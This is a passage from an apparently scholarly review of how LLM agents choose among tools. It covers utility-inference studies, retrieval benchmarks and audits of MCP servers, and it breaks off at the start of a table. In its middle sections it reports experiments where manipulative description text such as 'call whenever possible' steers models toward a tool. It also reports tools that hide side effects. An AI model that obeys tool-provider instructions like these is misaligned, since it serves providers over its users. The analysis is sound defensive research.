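where β is the size of the random part. If u is the match score and β equals τ, the two formulas are identical. An observer who saw only the choices could report that the agent has utilities of 2 for A, 1 for C and 0 for B, with β at 1, and would predict its behaviour perfectly. The agent might have done nothing but compare texts. Even the size of these utilities is arbitrary, since, as Yamin and colleagues note, multiplying the utilities and β by the same number leaves every probability unchanged.

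Adding more tools to the list doesn't help distinguish the two accounts, because under both formulas the odds of choosing A over B depend only on A and B. If a near-copy of A were added and took most of its calls from A and few from B, both formulas would be wrong, so the result wouldn't favor either account.

The problem remains when an agent always makes the same choice. If an agent can compare every pair of tools, and prefers A to B whenever it prefers A to C and C to B, then some utility function represents its preferences. Economists proved this long ago, as Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. For an agent that always takes the closest match, the match score is such a function. Any stable ranking can therefore be called a utility, so we learn very little from the statement that an agent "maximizes utility" by itself.

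The expected-utility account must also claim that the agent's utility for a call is made up of the probabilities, values and costs of its outcomes. This implies an exchange rate between reliability and price that depends on the value of success. If success is worth 10, a rise of ten percentage points in a tool's chance of success should attract the agent as much as a cut of 1 in its cost. If success is worth 100, the same rise should be worth a cut of 10. An agent that merely likes high success rates and low prices would have no reason to change its exchange rate when the stakes change.

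### Two changes that separate the accounts

To tell the accounts apart, a researcher has to break the link between a tool's text and its results. One way is to keep the text fixed and change the outcomes, for example by making a reliable tool fail. The other is to keep the outcomes fixed and change the text, for example by rewriting a description while the code stays the same. The predictions depend on what the agent knows:

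| Change | Relevance | Expected utility, if the agent knows the outcomes | Expected utility, if the agent sees only the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same text, different outcomes | No change | Moves to the better tool | No change |
| Same outcomes, different text | Moves to the better match | No change | May move to the better text |

An agent that sees only tool definitions can't respond to failures, so its lack of response isn't evidence against expected utility. With nothing else to go on, a clearer description may also be a reasonable sign of a better tool. So gpt-4o-mini's preference for the improved description in *From Docs to Descriptions* supports the relevance account less than it seems to. The model couldn't know that the servers were equivalent, and an agent guessing at outcomes might have made the same choice.

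The accounts make different predictions only when the agent has good information about outcomes. It can get this by calling the tools itself or by reading an outcome record, and researchers have begun to run experiments of both kinds. A record in the prompt is also text, so it could affect the match score. Researchers can control for this by swapping two tools' success rates, which keeps the same words and numbers in the prompt and should barely change the similarity between the request and each definition. They can also swap two numbers unrelated to performance, such as version numbers. If this changes the agent's choices just as much, the agent is probably reacting to the size of the numbers rather than their meaning.

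Rewriting a tool's description may add a new claim. If the new version includes "covers all countries", an agent could reasonably expect better results from the tool. A fair test changes the wording but not the claims, and gives the agent enough past results that the description adds no information about reliability.

An agent can respond clearly to outcomes without weighing them as the expected utility formula does. For example, an agent that always picked the tool with the highest success rate would pass the swap test while ignoring price. To show that an agent follows the formula, a researcher would have to vary success rates, prices and stakes separately and check that the agent trades them off at the rate the formula predicts.

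### Utilities inferred from models' choices

Three studies from 2026 show how well researchers can infer a language model's utilities from its answers. They cover medical diagnoses, writing tasks, and offers of flights, apartments and hotel rooms, but not tool choice, so what they imply for tools is partly guesswork.

Yamin and colleagues start from the fact that nobody can recover an agent's utilities without knowing its beliefs. In the three-tool example, an agent that picks A over B may value success at less than 4, or it may value success at 10 and believe that A works more than 85% of the time. Only the agent's beliefs about A could show which explanation is right.

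Yamin and colleagues therefore asked language models separately how likely each patient was to have the disease and whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer the decision. From the answers, they estimated the penalty each model assigns to a false alarm, a missed disease and a deferral. The estimated penalties, combined with the model's stated probabilities, accounted for 61% to 82% of its decisions, depending on the model. Penalties that the models reported when asked directly accounted for only 24% to 60%. The first range somewhat overstates the fit, because the researchers estimated the penalties from the same decisions, and because in some settings a model deferred almost every time, which is easy to fit.

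When the prompt included the model's own earlier probability, the match rose to between 85% and 100%. This fits Barkan and colleagues' results with coding contracts, where models also acted fairly consistently on probabilities the task had made them state. But including the probability changed more than the models' beliefs, because they also behaved as if deferring carried a larger penalty. When Yamin and colleagues assumed that only beliefs had changed, their predictions of how much accurate probabilities would improve decisions had a weak negative correlation with the actual improvements (−0.26). Adding a success rate to a tool's definition might have a similar effect. An agent could switch to the reliable tool partly because seeing the number leads it to give reliability more weight, and it would then trade reliability against price at a different rate than when no success rate is shown.

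A utility that predicts a model's choices well may have no influence on anything else the model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving people of one nationality or another, and fitted a utility to each model's choices. The fitted utilities correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of held-out choices. Zhou and Ackerman then gave the same models writing tasks and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won a competition. If the fitted utilities worked as incentives, a model should write better for an outcome it had ranked highly.

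Promising the models an outcome they ranked highly didn't make them write better. Judges who couldn't see the promised outcome preferred the text written for the high-ranked one 51.2% of the time, no different from chance. The models were able to write better, since text written after a direct appeal to make an effort won 76.8% of comparisons. They may not have believed in the sponsor, and writing well is a different kind of act from choosing. Still, the result suggests that a utility fitted to an agent's tool choices could forecast new choices from the same kind of list very well, yet fail as soon as a tool's price changed.

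Ford and colleagues asked for amounts of money, which are closer to what the expected-utility formula needs. They described a user's preferences to six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They then asked the models for the most the user would pay for an item, and for how much the price of one offer would have to change to make the user indifferent between it and another. A user who would pay up to $500 for a $400 flight and up to $450 for a $300 flight gains $100 from the first and $150 from the second. The price of the second flight would have to rise by $50 to make the user indifferent, so a consistent model should answer $50 when asked directly.

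None of the six models Ford and colleagues tested was consistent. They divided each model's questions into nine groups and checked whether a single set of values could explain the average answers in each group. Five models failed in all nine groups, and the sixth, Qwen 3.6 27B, failed in four. The test assumes that an offer is worth the item's value minus its price, just as the expected-utility formula subtracts the cost of a call.

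These results are consistent with the orderly choices that Zhou and Ackerman found, because a model can put options in a stable order and still give inconsistent answers about how far apart they are. Relevance ranking uses only the order, but expected utility needs the distances, because it weighs a gain in value against a risk of failure and a price. An agent that asked a language model what a successful call was worth to its user might therefore get a different V depending on how it phrased the question. The typical error was 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, but 19% to 45% for hotel rooms. The smaller errors would change the choice only between tools that were nearly tied.

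## What agents do when a tool's description and its performance come apart

To test whether agents choose tools by relevance ranking or expected utility, researchers have mostly rewritten a tool's description without changing what the tool does. The new wording strongly affects which tools agents choose, even when it has nothing to do with the request. An agent that sees only text might reasonably take a confident description as a sign of a good tool, so this is not necessarily a mistake. Whether the agent is right depends on how often descriptions are true and whether it changes its choice once it has better evidence.

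### Two copies of the same tool

In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave language models a choice between two copies of one tool. They took requests from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark that checks whether a model calls a function with the right arguments. Each request came with a single tool that could handle it. They added a copy with the same parameters and nearly the same name, and edited only the copy's description. They counted a tool as used if the model called it with the right arguments and never with wrong ones.

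Each request ran twice, once with each tool listed first, because order alone has a large effect. When the two descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 used the first tool in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%, almost always together with the first. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, used the first tool in 76.7% of cases and never used the second. A model that always picks the first tool will use both equally over the two runs, so an even split in the results can hide a very strong preference for whichever tool is listed first.

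The single edit that increased use the most added a sentence calling the tool the most effective for its purpose and telling the model to call it whenever possible. GPT-4.1 then used the edited tool 7.5 times as often as the original, and Qwen2.5-7B used it 7.8 times as often. Faghih and colleagues also combined this sentence with a longer description, a usage example, and claims about the tool's maintenance, its popularity and OpenAI's trust in it. The combined edit raised the ratios to 12.2 for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 for Qwen2.5-7B.

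Other edits worked on only some models. The table shows how often four models used the edited tool and, after the slash, the original. These figures come from a larger test of 1,316 cases, counting both orders.

| Added to the description | GPT-4.1 | o4-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | ToolACE-2-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most effective, call whenever possible | 87.5% / 10.6% | 87.2% / 0.0% | 83.5% / 4.4% | 65.1% / 18.9% |
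| Actively maintained | 87.7% / 20.6% | 83.8% / 1.7% | 68.5% / 19.2% | 41.3% / 40.5% |
| Usage example | 50.4% / 40.6% | 50.5% / 33.7% | 57.3% / 29.5% | 50.0% / 29.0% |
| Trusted by OpenAI | 61.6% / 48.0% | 76.0% / 8.8% | 45.4% / 42.6% | 41.4% / 41.6% |
| Trusted by over 100,000 users | 64.7% / 51.4% | 58.8% / 27.3% | 45.0% / 43.0% | 40.7% / 41.3% |
| Combined edit | 78.1% / 9.7% | 45.4% / 37.8% | 78.6% / 5.4% | 49.7% / 17.1% |

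OpenAI's o4-mini never used the original when the copy had the assertive sentence, but it split its choices almost evenly when the copy had the combined edit, which includes the same sentence. Averaged over all ten models, the copy with only the assertive sentence beat the original by 81.8% to 7.3%, while the copy with the combined edit won by 56.3% to 18.3%. So more praise didn't always attract more calls. The combined edit put the assertive sentence at the start of a much longer text, which may have weakened the sentence's effect.

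Rewriting a description in a professional or casual tone, or adding a translation, made little difference to GPT-4.1 or Qwen2.5-7B.

Strict relevance ranking doesn't easily explain these results. Adding a sentence about maintenance to a weather tool's description doesn't bring it closer in meaning to a question about the weather, and might slightly lower their cosine similarity. Yet the addition made GPT-4.1 more than four times as likely to use the edited tool. Relevance ranking can still describe the search step, which only compares texts, but the model's final choice must depend on something besides how well the description matches the request. A supporter could broaden "relevance" to include signs of quality, but the account would then be hard to distinguish from one in which the agent estimates expected utility from text.

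The sizes of the effects may not carry over to current models. Seven of the ten models had about 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the other three were OpenAI models from 2025 or earlier. The test also involved only two tools and one step, and nobody ran the tools. Security researchers have shown that attackers can exploit agents' sensitivity to tool descriptions by writing ones designed to attract an agent.

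### Five services that can all answer

Real competing services differ by more than one added sentence. To study them, Blankenstein and colleagues built ten groups of five services from the RapidAPI collection used in ToolBench. They started with a common task, such as weather forecasting or translation, and used embeddings to find services with similar definitions. They then used GPT-4 to remove any service that couldn't do the same job, and checked the groups by hand. For each group, they had GPT-4 write 100 requests that all five services could answer, and removed those that favoured one provider.

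Each model saw every request five times, with the list rotated so that each service came first once. Blankenstein and colleagues measured bias as the distance between the model's choices and an even split among K tools:

bias = ½ Σ |Pᵢ − 1/K|

Here Pᵢ is the share of choices that went to tool i. If a model gives one of five services 60% of its choices and the others 10% each, its bias is 0.4, which means 40% of the choices would have to move to make the split even. A model that always picks the same service has a bias of 0.8. The same formula was also applied to positions in the list.

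Across seven models, average bias towards particular services ranged from 0.25 to 0.37, and bias towards positions from 0.17 to 0.50. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had the weakest preferences among services and the strongest among positions. This fits how models behaved within individual groups, where they tended to rely on position when no service stood out. Most of the models favoured the same services, so the preferences probably have common causes.

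An even split gets the best score for bias, which is fair only if the five services perform equally well. Blankenstein and colleagues chose services that do the same job but did not compare their accuracy, speed or price. An agent that picked the most reliable service every time would get the worst possible score. Without data on how the favoured services perform, the uneven choices are therefore still compatible with expected utility.

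To find out what influenced the models' choices, the researchers compared each service's share of choices with seven features, including its age, the length of its description and the number of promotional words it used. Similarity between the requests and the service's description was the best predictor overall. Its correlation with the share of choices was 0.41 for Qwen and 0.33 for Gemini, but only 0.11 for GPT-4.1 mini, which could be due to chance. Together, the seven features explained 14% of the variation for GPT-4.1 mini and 39% for ToolLLaMA, an older model trained to use tools.

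These correlations may understate the role of text matching, because the researchers had picked services with similar definitions, so similarity varied too little to explain much of the choices. Promotional words also had almost no correlation with choices, although praise had a strong effect in Faghih and colleagues' test. The two findings can both be right, because a count of words such as "efficient" and "robust" is a poor measure of claims as direct as "the most effective function for this purpose", and such claims may be rare in ordinary descriptions.

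Changing the text gave clearer evidence than the correlations. When Blankenstein and colleagues replaced the description of each group's most popular service with random characters, an average of 42% of Gemini's choices moved. Swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular services moved 34%. Changes to names had smaller and less predictable effects. The results varied widely between groups, and the swap reversed the two services' popularity in one group but changed almost nothing in another.

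Gemini's choices became more uneven when all the tool names and descriptions were random characters. Neither relevance ranking nor expected utility predicts which tool a model will prefer when the text has almost no meaning, so some preferences seem to come from habits that have little to do with relevance or outcomes.

Training can create such a preference. Further training of Qwen3-8B on about 3.5 million tokens of text that repeatedly mentioned one language-identification service raised that service's share of choices from 0.6% to 12.8%. The definitions in the prompt were unchanged, so a better match between the request and the definition can't explain the increase. The training text also contained no results from actual calls, although a model might take frequent mentions as a sign that a service is well established. Even after training, the service's share was below the 20% that an even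 split would give it.

To reduce bias in tool choice, Blankenstein and colleagues use a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, to list the tools that can do the job, and the system then picks one of them at random. In a test with eight candidates per request, 99.6% of the tools Qwen3-14B listed were suitable, and it listed 88.6% of all the suitable tools. With this method, GPT-4.1 mini's average bias fell from 0.34 to 0.11 for services and from 0.42 to 0.08 for positions.

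Random choice treats providers fairly, but it can be worse for the user. If three suitable tools succeed 95%, 90% and 55% of the time, picking at random succeeds 80% of the time, compared with 95% for the best tool. An agent with no record of the tools' past results loses nothing on average by picking at random among tools that look equally good. Picking at random also gives every provider some calls, and a developer could use the results to build a record and choose better later.

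### A helpful tool that the agent left unused

The opposite mismatch occurs when an agent does not call a tool that would help, even though the tool's description recommends it. *The Navigation Paradox in Large-Context Agentic Coding* (Paipuru, 2026) found many such cases with CodeCompass, a tool that shows a coding agent which files import, build on or create objects from a given file. An agent that changes one file can use it to find others that need changing.

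Paipuru gave Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, 30 tasks on a small web application. Each trial's score was the share of required files that the agent read or edited, whether or not its changes worked. In 88 trials, the agent had access to a tool called CodeCompass, and the prompt told it to call the tool before editing. The agent never called it in 51 of those trials (58%). The average score was 99.5% in trials where the agent used the tool and 80.2% in trials where it did not.

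That gap can't be read as the effect of the tool, because nobody assigned trials at random to using it. Whether the agent called CodeCompass depended almost entirely on the kind of task:

| Kind of task | Trials that used CodeCompass | Average score with CodeCompass available | Average score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files that a keyword search can find | 6 of 27 | 88.9% | 90.0% |
| Files linked by chains of imports | 0 of 30 | 76.4% | 79.7% |
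| Files linked in ways the request doesn't suggest | 31 of 31 | 99.4% | 76.2% |

All but six of the trials that used the tool came from the last row, and all the trials that ignored it came from other rows. The comparison of 99.5% with 80.2% is therefore mostly between different tasks. The last row alone gives a better estimate, since making CodeCompass available raised the score there by 23 points on the same tasks. The experiment can't show whether CodeCompass would have helped on tasks with chains of imports, because the agent never used it on them.

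Paipuru suggests that the agent skipped CodeCompass because its ordinary search already found about 80% of the files on the easier tasks. This is an expected-utility explanation, in which the likely gain did not justify another call. It fits the pattern of use poorly, because the agent used CodeCompass more often on the keyword tasks, where it already scored 90% without help, than on the import tasks, where it had more to gain. The number of calls needed may explain part of this, since the tool returns only direct neighbours and a long chain of imports would take several calls.

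A simple relevance account also has trouble explaining this pattern. The tool's description advised using it before editing any file, and every task involved a code change, so the description should have matched all the tasks about equally well. The prompt explains some of the difference. On the hidden-link tasks, the agent used the tool in 30 of 35 early trials, and in all 31 trials after Paipuru added a checklist at the end of the prompt. But even the earlier rate was far above zero, so something about the tasks must also have mattered.

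The study covers one model and one codebase, and its single author also built the tool. It still suggests that a clear description, or even an instruction, may not be enough to make an agent choose a tool. The agent had no record of how much CodeCompass had helped on earlier tasks, so it had to guess the benefit.

### How often descriptions are wrong

An agent has good reason to trust descriptions if they are usually true. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared descriptions with code for 19,200 tools on 2,214 Python servers. They asked a language model about each pair twice, once whether the description and code agreed and once whether they disagreed. If the answers conflicted, they used a third prompt to decide between them.

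The study found a mismatch in 1,907 tools, about 11% of those that had a description, across 775 servers (35% of the total). Another 2,170 tools had no description at all. Because 8% of the servers accounted for 60% of the mismatched tools, an agent's exposure depends heavily on which servers it connects to.

The true number is probably somewhat higher. The researchers checked 200 tools that the system had passed and found 5 missed mismatches. They also checked 200 that it had flagged and found 8 false alarms. Applying those error rates to the full collection gives about 2,200 mismatched tools, or 13% of those with descriptions. The estimate is rough because it depends on only five missed cases.

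The most common problem, in 35% of the mismatched tools, was a description of something the code didn't do. One tool was described as providing local weather forecasts but looked up exchange rates. Another, according to its description, asked for the user's approval before placing an order on a financial exchange, but it placed the order without asking. In about a quarter of the mismatched tools, the main problem was an undisclosed side effect. For example, a tool described as converting PDF files locally uploaded them to an outside service.

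Omissions and confusing wording are also common. *From Docs to Descriptions* sorted the flaws in descriptions from 10,831 servers into 18 types. The descriptions gave a parameter the wrong meaning in 3,449 cases, omitted what the tool returns in 3,093, did not explain when to use the tool in 2,972, and described behaviour that was missing from the code in 572. The paper is inconsistent about whether it counts servers or tools, so these figures are hard to turn into rates.

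Some of these flaws affect an agent's choices. The paper's experiment compared good and poor descriptions for ten kinds of server, with the code unchanged, and measured how often gpt-4o-mini chose each version. A clear account of the tool's purpose raised its share of choices from 6.2% to 17.8%, and an accurate description raised it from 7.1% to 15.9%. Covering parameters, results and side effects made less difference, and brevity made almost none.

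The effect of purpose was largest for short, vague requests, at 14.2 percentage points, and fell to 9.5 points for detailed ones. The effect of complete information rose from 3.6 to 8.3 points as requests became more detailed. Both trends fit the relevance account, because a detailed request gives the model more facts to match to the description.

The effect of accuracy is more surprising, because gpt-4o-mini couldn't check the description against the code. The reason may be that accurate descriptions contained more specific details about limits and parameters. If accurate descriptions are also more specific outside the experiment, agents that choose specific descriptions would end up with more accurate ones, even if they couldn't detect errors.

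Together, these studies suggest that an agent can usually, but not always, trust a description of what a tool does. They give much less reason to trust claims about how well the tool works. A developer who reads the code can check that a tool returns forecasts, but not that it is the most effective one available. Neither study measured whether tools with confident descriptions succeed more often than others.

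### When a confident description is evidence

The expected-utility reply to the wording experiments is that the models were making reasonable guesses. In an invented example, half of all weather tools are reliable. Developers of reliable tools write "actively maintained" 40% of the time, and developers of unreliable ones write it 20% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a tool with the claim is reliable is:

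P(reliable | claim) = (0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 67%

For a tool without the claim, the chance is 43%. An agent choosing between two otherwise identical tools at the same price should therefore always pick the one with the claim.

When two tools seem otherwise equal, an agent should choose the one with the more confident description, even if the claim is only slightly informative, because a small advantage is enough to break a tie. A ten-to-one ratio in tool use therefore doesn't show that a model overestimates the value of a confident description. A better test is how much contrary evidence the model would need before it chose the other tool.

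The reply also holds only if such claims are more common among good tools than bad ones. Adding a sentence to a description takes a developer no effort, and Faghih and colleagues have shown that it can attract many more calls. If every developer added "actively maintained", the phrase would no longer help an agent tell good tools from bad ones. An agent that still favoured tools with the phrase could then choose badly, even if favouring them had once been sensible.

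Some of the experimental results already count against the reply. Faghih and colleagues tested the two halves of their assertive sentence separately. When the description claimed that the tool was the most effective function, GPT-4.1 used the edited tool 4.4 times as often as the original, which could be a response to evidence about quality. The instruction to call the function whenever possible contains no such evidence, but GPT-4.1 still used the edited tool 3.0 times as often. For Qwen2.5-7B, the ratios were 3.2 and 2.0.

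The simplest explanation for the instruction's effect is that models learn to follow instructions and don't always distinguish a tool provider's instructions from their user's. Neither relevance ranking nor expected utility includes this cause. Obeying might be reasonable when the company that runs the agent wrote the description, since the instruction could reflect its wishes. It makes less sense in a public catalogue, where competing providers all want agents to call their tools more often.

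GPT-4.1's response to popularity figures is also hard to explain as a judgement about quality. It used a tool 1.25 times as often as the same tool with its original description when the edited description claimed over 10,000 users, 1.29 times with 100,000 and 1.27 times with 10 million. Claims of 1,000 and 100,000 GitHub stars, which developers give to projects they like, produced ratios of 1.18 and 1.16. If the model had treated popularity as evidence of quality, claiming a thousand times as many users should have had a larger effect. It seems to have responded to the presence of a popularity claim but not to its size. However, the test compared each claim only with the unedited description, and a direct choice between 10,000 and 10 million users might have turned out differently.

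A defender of expected utility could answer that the model discounted all the large numbers equally, or that the combined edit made o4-mini less likely to choose the tool because it sounded like advertising. Both explanations are possible, but the theory did not predict either one beforehand.

### What should happen when the agent has a record

A fairer test gives the agent a reliable outcome record along with the descriptions. Suppose it begins by expecting an 80% success rate from a confidently described tool and 70% from a plainly described one, and gives these expectations the same weight as ten observed calls. It then learns that each tool worked on 900 of its last 1,000 calls. Its estimates should become:

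confident tool: (8 + 900) / (10 + 1,000) = 89.9%

plain tool: (7 + 900) / (10 + 1,000) = 89.8%

The difference has shrunk from 10 percentage points to 0.1. If the plain tool had worked on 920 calls, its estimate would be 91.8%, and the agent should choose it if the costs and stakes are equal.

An agent can reasonably give more weight to the wording of a tool's description when the tool's record is short. If each tool had worked on nine of ten calls, the same method would give estimates of 85% and 80%. An experiment that shows the agent only a few past results therefore can't refute the expected-utility reply.

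An experiment in which two tools have identical records cannot show whether an agent maximizes expected utility. When the tools' expected utilities are equal, the agent may use any detail to decide, including praise in a description. A decisive test has to give the plainly described tool a better record. If an agent understands and trusts a long record in which that tool succeeds clearly more often, but still prefers the one with the confident description, it is not maximizing expected utility. Researchers could then improve the plainly described tool's record step by step until the agent switches. The gap in success rates at that point would measure how many percentage points of reliability a sentence of praise can offset.

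The researchers would also have to list the tools in both orders, since position alone had a large effect on GPT-4.1's choices. They should separately ask the model to state each tool's success rate and how much it trusts the record. Otherwise, they couldn't distinguish a model that misread the numbers from one that read them correctly and chose the tool with the better description anyway.

None of the three studies of wording includes this test. None of the seven features in Blankenstein and colleagues' study is a price, latency or success rate. *From Docs to Descriptions* gave gpt-4o-mini no results from earlier calls. Faghih and colleagues recommend giving models data on how tools have behaved, which a trusted third party or a decentralized system would collect from other agents. They didn't test whether such data would outweigh a persuasive description.

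Barkan and colleagues' experiment with coding contracts suggests that models may differ in how they respond when a tool doesn't perform as described. Claude Sonnet 3.5 adjusted to its own failures better than GPT-4.1 did. But the models were judging their own coding ability, and they might treat an outside tool's failures differently.

Repeated failures are a natural way to test whether an agent responds to outcomes within a task, but only if the agent can recognize them. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* describes a survey in which researchers started 1,470 MCP servers and had GPT-4.1 plan calls to their tools. The protocol lets a server mark a failed call with an error flag. GPT-4.1 judged that 3,536 (59%) of 5,983 results without this flag contained errors. One web search tool, for instance, returned only "error: job".

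A success record based on the error flag would have counted all of these calls as successful. Many servers needed a login that the researchers didn't have, and GPT-4.1 may have misjudged some results, so the 59% is not a normal failure rate. Still, it shows that a developer can't build a reliable record just by counting flags. An agent that keeps calling a tool that returns unclear errors may not detect that the calls have failed.

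The length and delay of a tool's responses can be just as hard to predict from its definition. In the same survey, half of the 1,312 tools that ran successfully returned 98 tokens or fewer on average, but one returned an average of 557,766, more than many models can read at once. Microsoft recommends that developers publish the expected length and delay of their tools' responses. An agent could use these figures to estimate how many tokens and how much time a tool will use before first calling it, though they may be as unreliable as a provider's other claims.

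## Whether better relevance ranking leads to more completed tasks

Microsoft's survey of MCP servers found that checking whether a tool call worked takes time and is easy to get wrong. Researchers therefore mostly grade a tool search without running anything, by comparing its shortlist with a list of labelled tools. This grade is useful to a developer only if agents complete more tasks when the search scores higher.

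Let c be the share of tasks for which the shortlist contains every tool the agent needs. If the agent's success rate is a on those tasks and b on the others, then:

task success rate = c · a + (1 − c) · b

Better ranking raises c, the share of tasks for which the agent gets the right tools. If its success rates with those tools (a) and without them (b) stay the same, raising c by ten percentage points adds 10 × (a − b) points to the overall success rate. That is ten points if the agent always succeeds with the right tools and always fails without them, but only two if it succeeds on 50% of tasks with them and 30% without.

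### General-purpose search on 43,000 tools

*Retrieval Models Aren't Tool-Savvy* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents ToolRet, a benchmark that merges 34 datasets and has 7,615 tasks and 43,215 tools. About 37,000 of the tools are web APIs, and the rest are code functions and app functions. The benchmark's main score, nDCG@10, gives each correct tool in the top ten a credit of 1/log₂(rank + 1) and expresses the total as a percentage of the highest possible total. When only one tool is correct, the score is 100 if it ranks first, 50 if it ranks third and 29 if it ranks tenth.

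Models that do well in ordinary document search did badly here. The best embedding model, NV-Embed-v1, scored 33.8, and its top ten results contained all the labelled tools for only 32% of tasks. ColBERT, a strong neural model for document search, scored 19.5, below BM25 at 22.3. Adding a second model to reorder the results raised NV-Embed-v1's score to 35.5 at best, and one such model lowered it to 28.9.

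One reason for the low scores is that requests share few words with tool definitions. Shi and colleagues measured the overlap with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts have in common, and found 0.06 in ToolRet, compared with 0.27 in MTEB, a standard collection of document-search tests. Users describe a goal, while tool definitions describe an operation and its parameters, so BM25 has few shared words to match and an embedding model has to rely on meaning alone.

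Low overlap can't be the whole explanation, because BM25 depends most on shared words and still beat ColBERT. Shi and colleagues also point out that these models were trained to find passages that answer a question rather than tools that can carry out a request. Further training on more than 200,000 requests paired with tools improved every model they tried.

Scores also rose when each request came with a short instruction about what to look for, from 22.3 to 36.5 for BM25 and from 33.8 to 42.7 for NV-Embed-v1. But GPT-4o wrote these instructions to describe what the correct tools do, so they partly give away the answer, and an agent that writes its own search query doesn't have that help.

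To test whether retrieval affects task completion, the researchers replaced the official set of about ten tools in ToolBench tasks with tools found by search. When a standard embedding model did the search, GPT-3.5's pass rate on one group of tasks fell from 62.0% to 50.6%. After the extra training, retrieval scores rose, and the pass rates of GPT-3.5 and ToolLLaMA rose by 10% to 20%, according to the paper.

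This is good evidence that better search can help, since the tasks and the agents stayed the same. The size of the gain is less certain. The extra training data included ToolBench's own training set, so the retrievers had been trained on similar requests. The paper's pass rate also depends partly on whether the agent successfully called the target tools, so it relies on the same labels as the retrieval score.

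Newer retrievers score higher on ToolRet, but the benchmark is still hard. *Tool Retrievers Are Underestimated* tested ten retrievers on the ToolRet requests with fuller tool documentation, so its scores aren't comparable with those from 2025. Averaged over the three kinds of tool, BM25 scored 39.4, NV-Embed-v1 40.3, and the newer general-purpose model Qwen3-Embedding-8B 45.8. Tool-Embed-4B, which was trained for tool search, scored 52.0. For web APIs, its top ten results contained every labelled tool for only 37% of requests.

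ToolRet is also still used as a hard test. *When Tool-Backed Skill Retrieval Fails* (2026) uses it because retrieval on another benchmark, StableToolBench, is already nearly perfect. *Multi-Field Tool Retrieval* (2026) leaves ToolRet out because some of its source datasets are ambiguously or poorly documented. Some of the low scores on ToolRet may therefore be due more to bad tool descriptions than to bad search, although tools in public MCP catalogues are also often badly described.

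### Two models that found the same tools

*MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 258 tasks that involve images, such as reading figures from product photos and filling a shopping cart. The simulated apps have 511 tools in total. An agent finds tools by writing a query for a simple keyword search, and it can search again at any point.

The three strongest models found 87% to 88% of the tools used in each task's reference solution and called 81% to 83% of them. Yet the best model, Claude 4.5 Opus, completed only 48.8% of the tasks. Claude 4.5 Sonnet found and called nearly the same share of those tools as Opus but completed 33.7% of the tasks.

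Ma and colleagues conclude that finding tools is not what limits strong models. By itself, the comparison supports only the claim that finding tools doesn't explain the gap between these two models. Missed tools could still hold both models back, because an average of 87% can leave many tasks with a tool missing. If a task needs five tools and the search has an independent 87% chance of finding each, it finds all five only about half the time.

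The models' failures are better evidence for the conclusion. In 53% of Opus's 132 failures, the agent followed the right steps but got a fact wrong, usually by misreading an image. In under a quarter, it failed to carry out the main action. Most failures caused by a missing tool would probably fall into that group. In the formula, a was low even when c was high. As newer models get better at reading images, a should rise, and finding every tool would then matter more.

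Weaker models may already have more to gain from better search. GLM 4.6V found only 70% of the expected tools and completed 19% of the tasks, though it may have had other weaknesses. Catalogue size mattered surprisingly little. Combining the 511 tools into as few as 30 larger ones with the same functions changed success rates only slightly and in no consistent direction.

### How often chance would find a relevant tool

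Recall can't fall when a system adds tools to a shortlist, so a search that returns the entire catalogue has perfect recall. Repantis, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The 99% Success Paradox*, correct for this by comparing a search with random choice. If R of the N tools in a catalogue are relevant, a random shortlist of K tools contains at least one of them with probability:

P(chance) = 1 − C(N − R, K) / C(N, K)

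Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the share of possible shortlists with no relevant tool. The researchers' measure, Bits-over-Random, is:

bits = log₂(observed success rate / P(chance))

A search that does no better than chance scores 0, and each extra bit means that it does twice as well.

Their example has 58 tools, of which about four are relevant to a typical task. There are 4,582,116 possible shortlists of five tools, and 3,162,510 of them miss all four relevant ones. A random shortlist of five therefore contains at least one relevant tool 31% of the time. The same calculation for other lengths gives:

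| Tools on the shortlist | Chance of at least one relevant tool | Bits for a perfect search | Chance of all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9% | 3.86 | 0% |
| 5 | 31.0% | 1.69 | 0.001% |
| 10 | 54.1% | 0.89 | 0.05% |
| 20 | 82.6% | 0.28 | 1.1% |
| 58 | 100% | 0 | 100% |

A developer whose 20-tool shortlists always contain a relevant tool might report a success rate of 100%, but a random search would manage 83%.

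Repantis and colleagues also argue that an agent shown all 58 tools is in a "collapse zone", where even a perfect selector does almost no better than chance, and they link this to agents' wrong choices. That doesn't follow, because the measure scores only the shortlist, not the model's choice from it. A score of zero means only that the search hasn't narrowed the catalogue. A model that reads all 58 definitions and picks a relevant tool has still succeeded where a random pick would succeed 6.9% of the time, which is worth 3.86 bits.

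One experiment measured how a longer list affects a language model, but with documents instead of tools. The model answered multiple-choice questions about 20 Newsgroups, a collection of 11,314 online posts, after reading either 10 or 100 retrieved posts. With 100 posts, every search found at least one post from the right newsgroup, compared with 94% or 95% of searches with 10. Yet the model's accuracy fell from 66% to 50% when BM25 chose the posts, and from 68% to 58% with SPLADE, a neural form of keyword search.

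A long list of tool definitions could distract an agent in the same way. But each figure comes from only 50 questions, so the drops of 16 and 10 points are eight and five answers.

### Whether a shorter list helps the model choose

A later test with real tool definitions found a smaller effect. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, trained a small program to go down a BM25 ranking and decide after each tool whether to stop, much as CAM-DF does. If the shortlist contains the correct tool, the program earns −log₂ P(chance), less a small charge for each step. In a catalogue of 370 tools with one correct answer, finding it with a list of one earns 8.5, and finding it with a list of five earns 6.2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then had to choose one tool from each list:

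| Shortlist | Correct tool on the list | Claude picks it when it is there | Correct choices overall |
|---|---|---|---|
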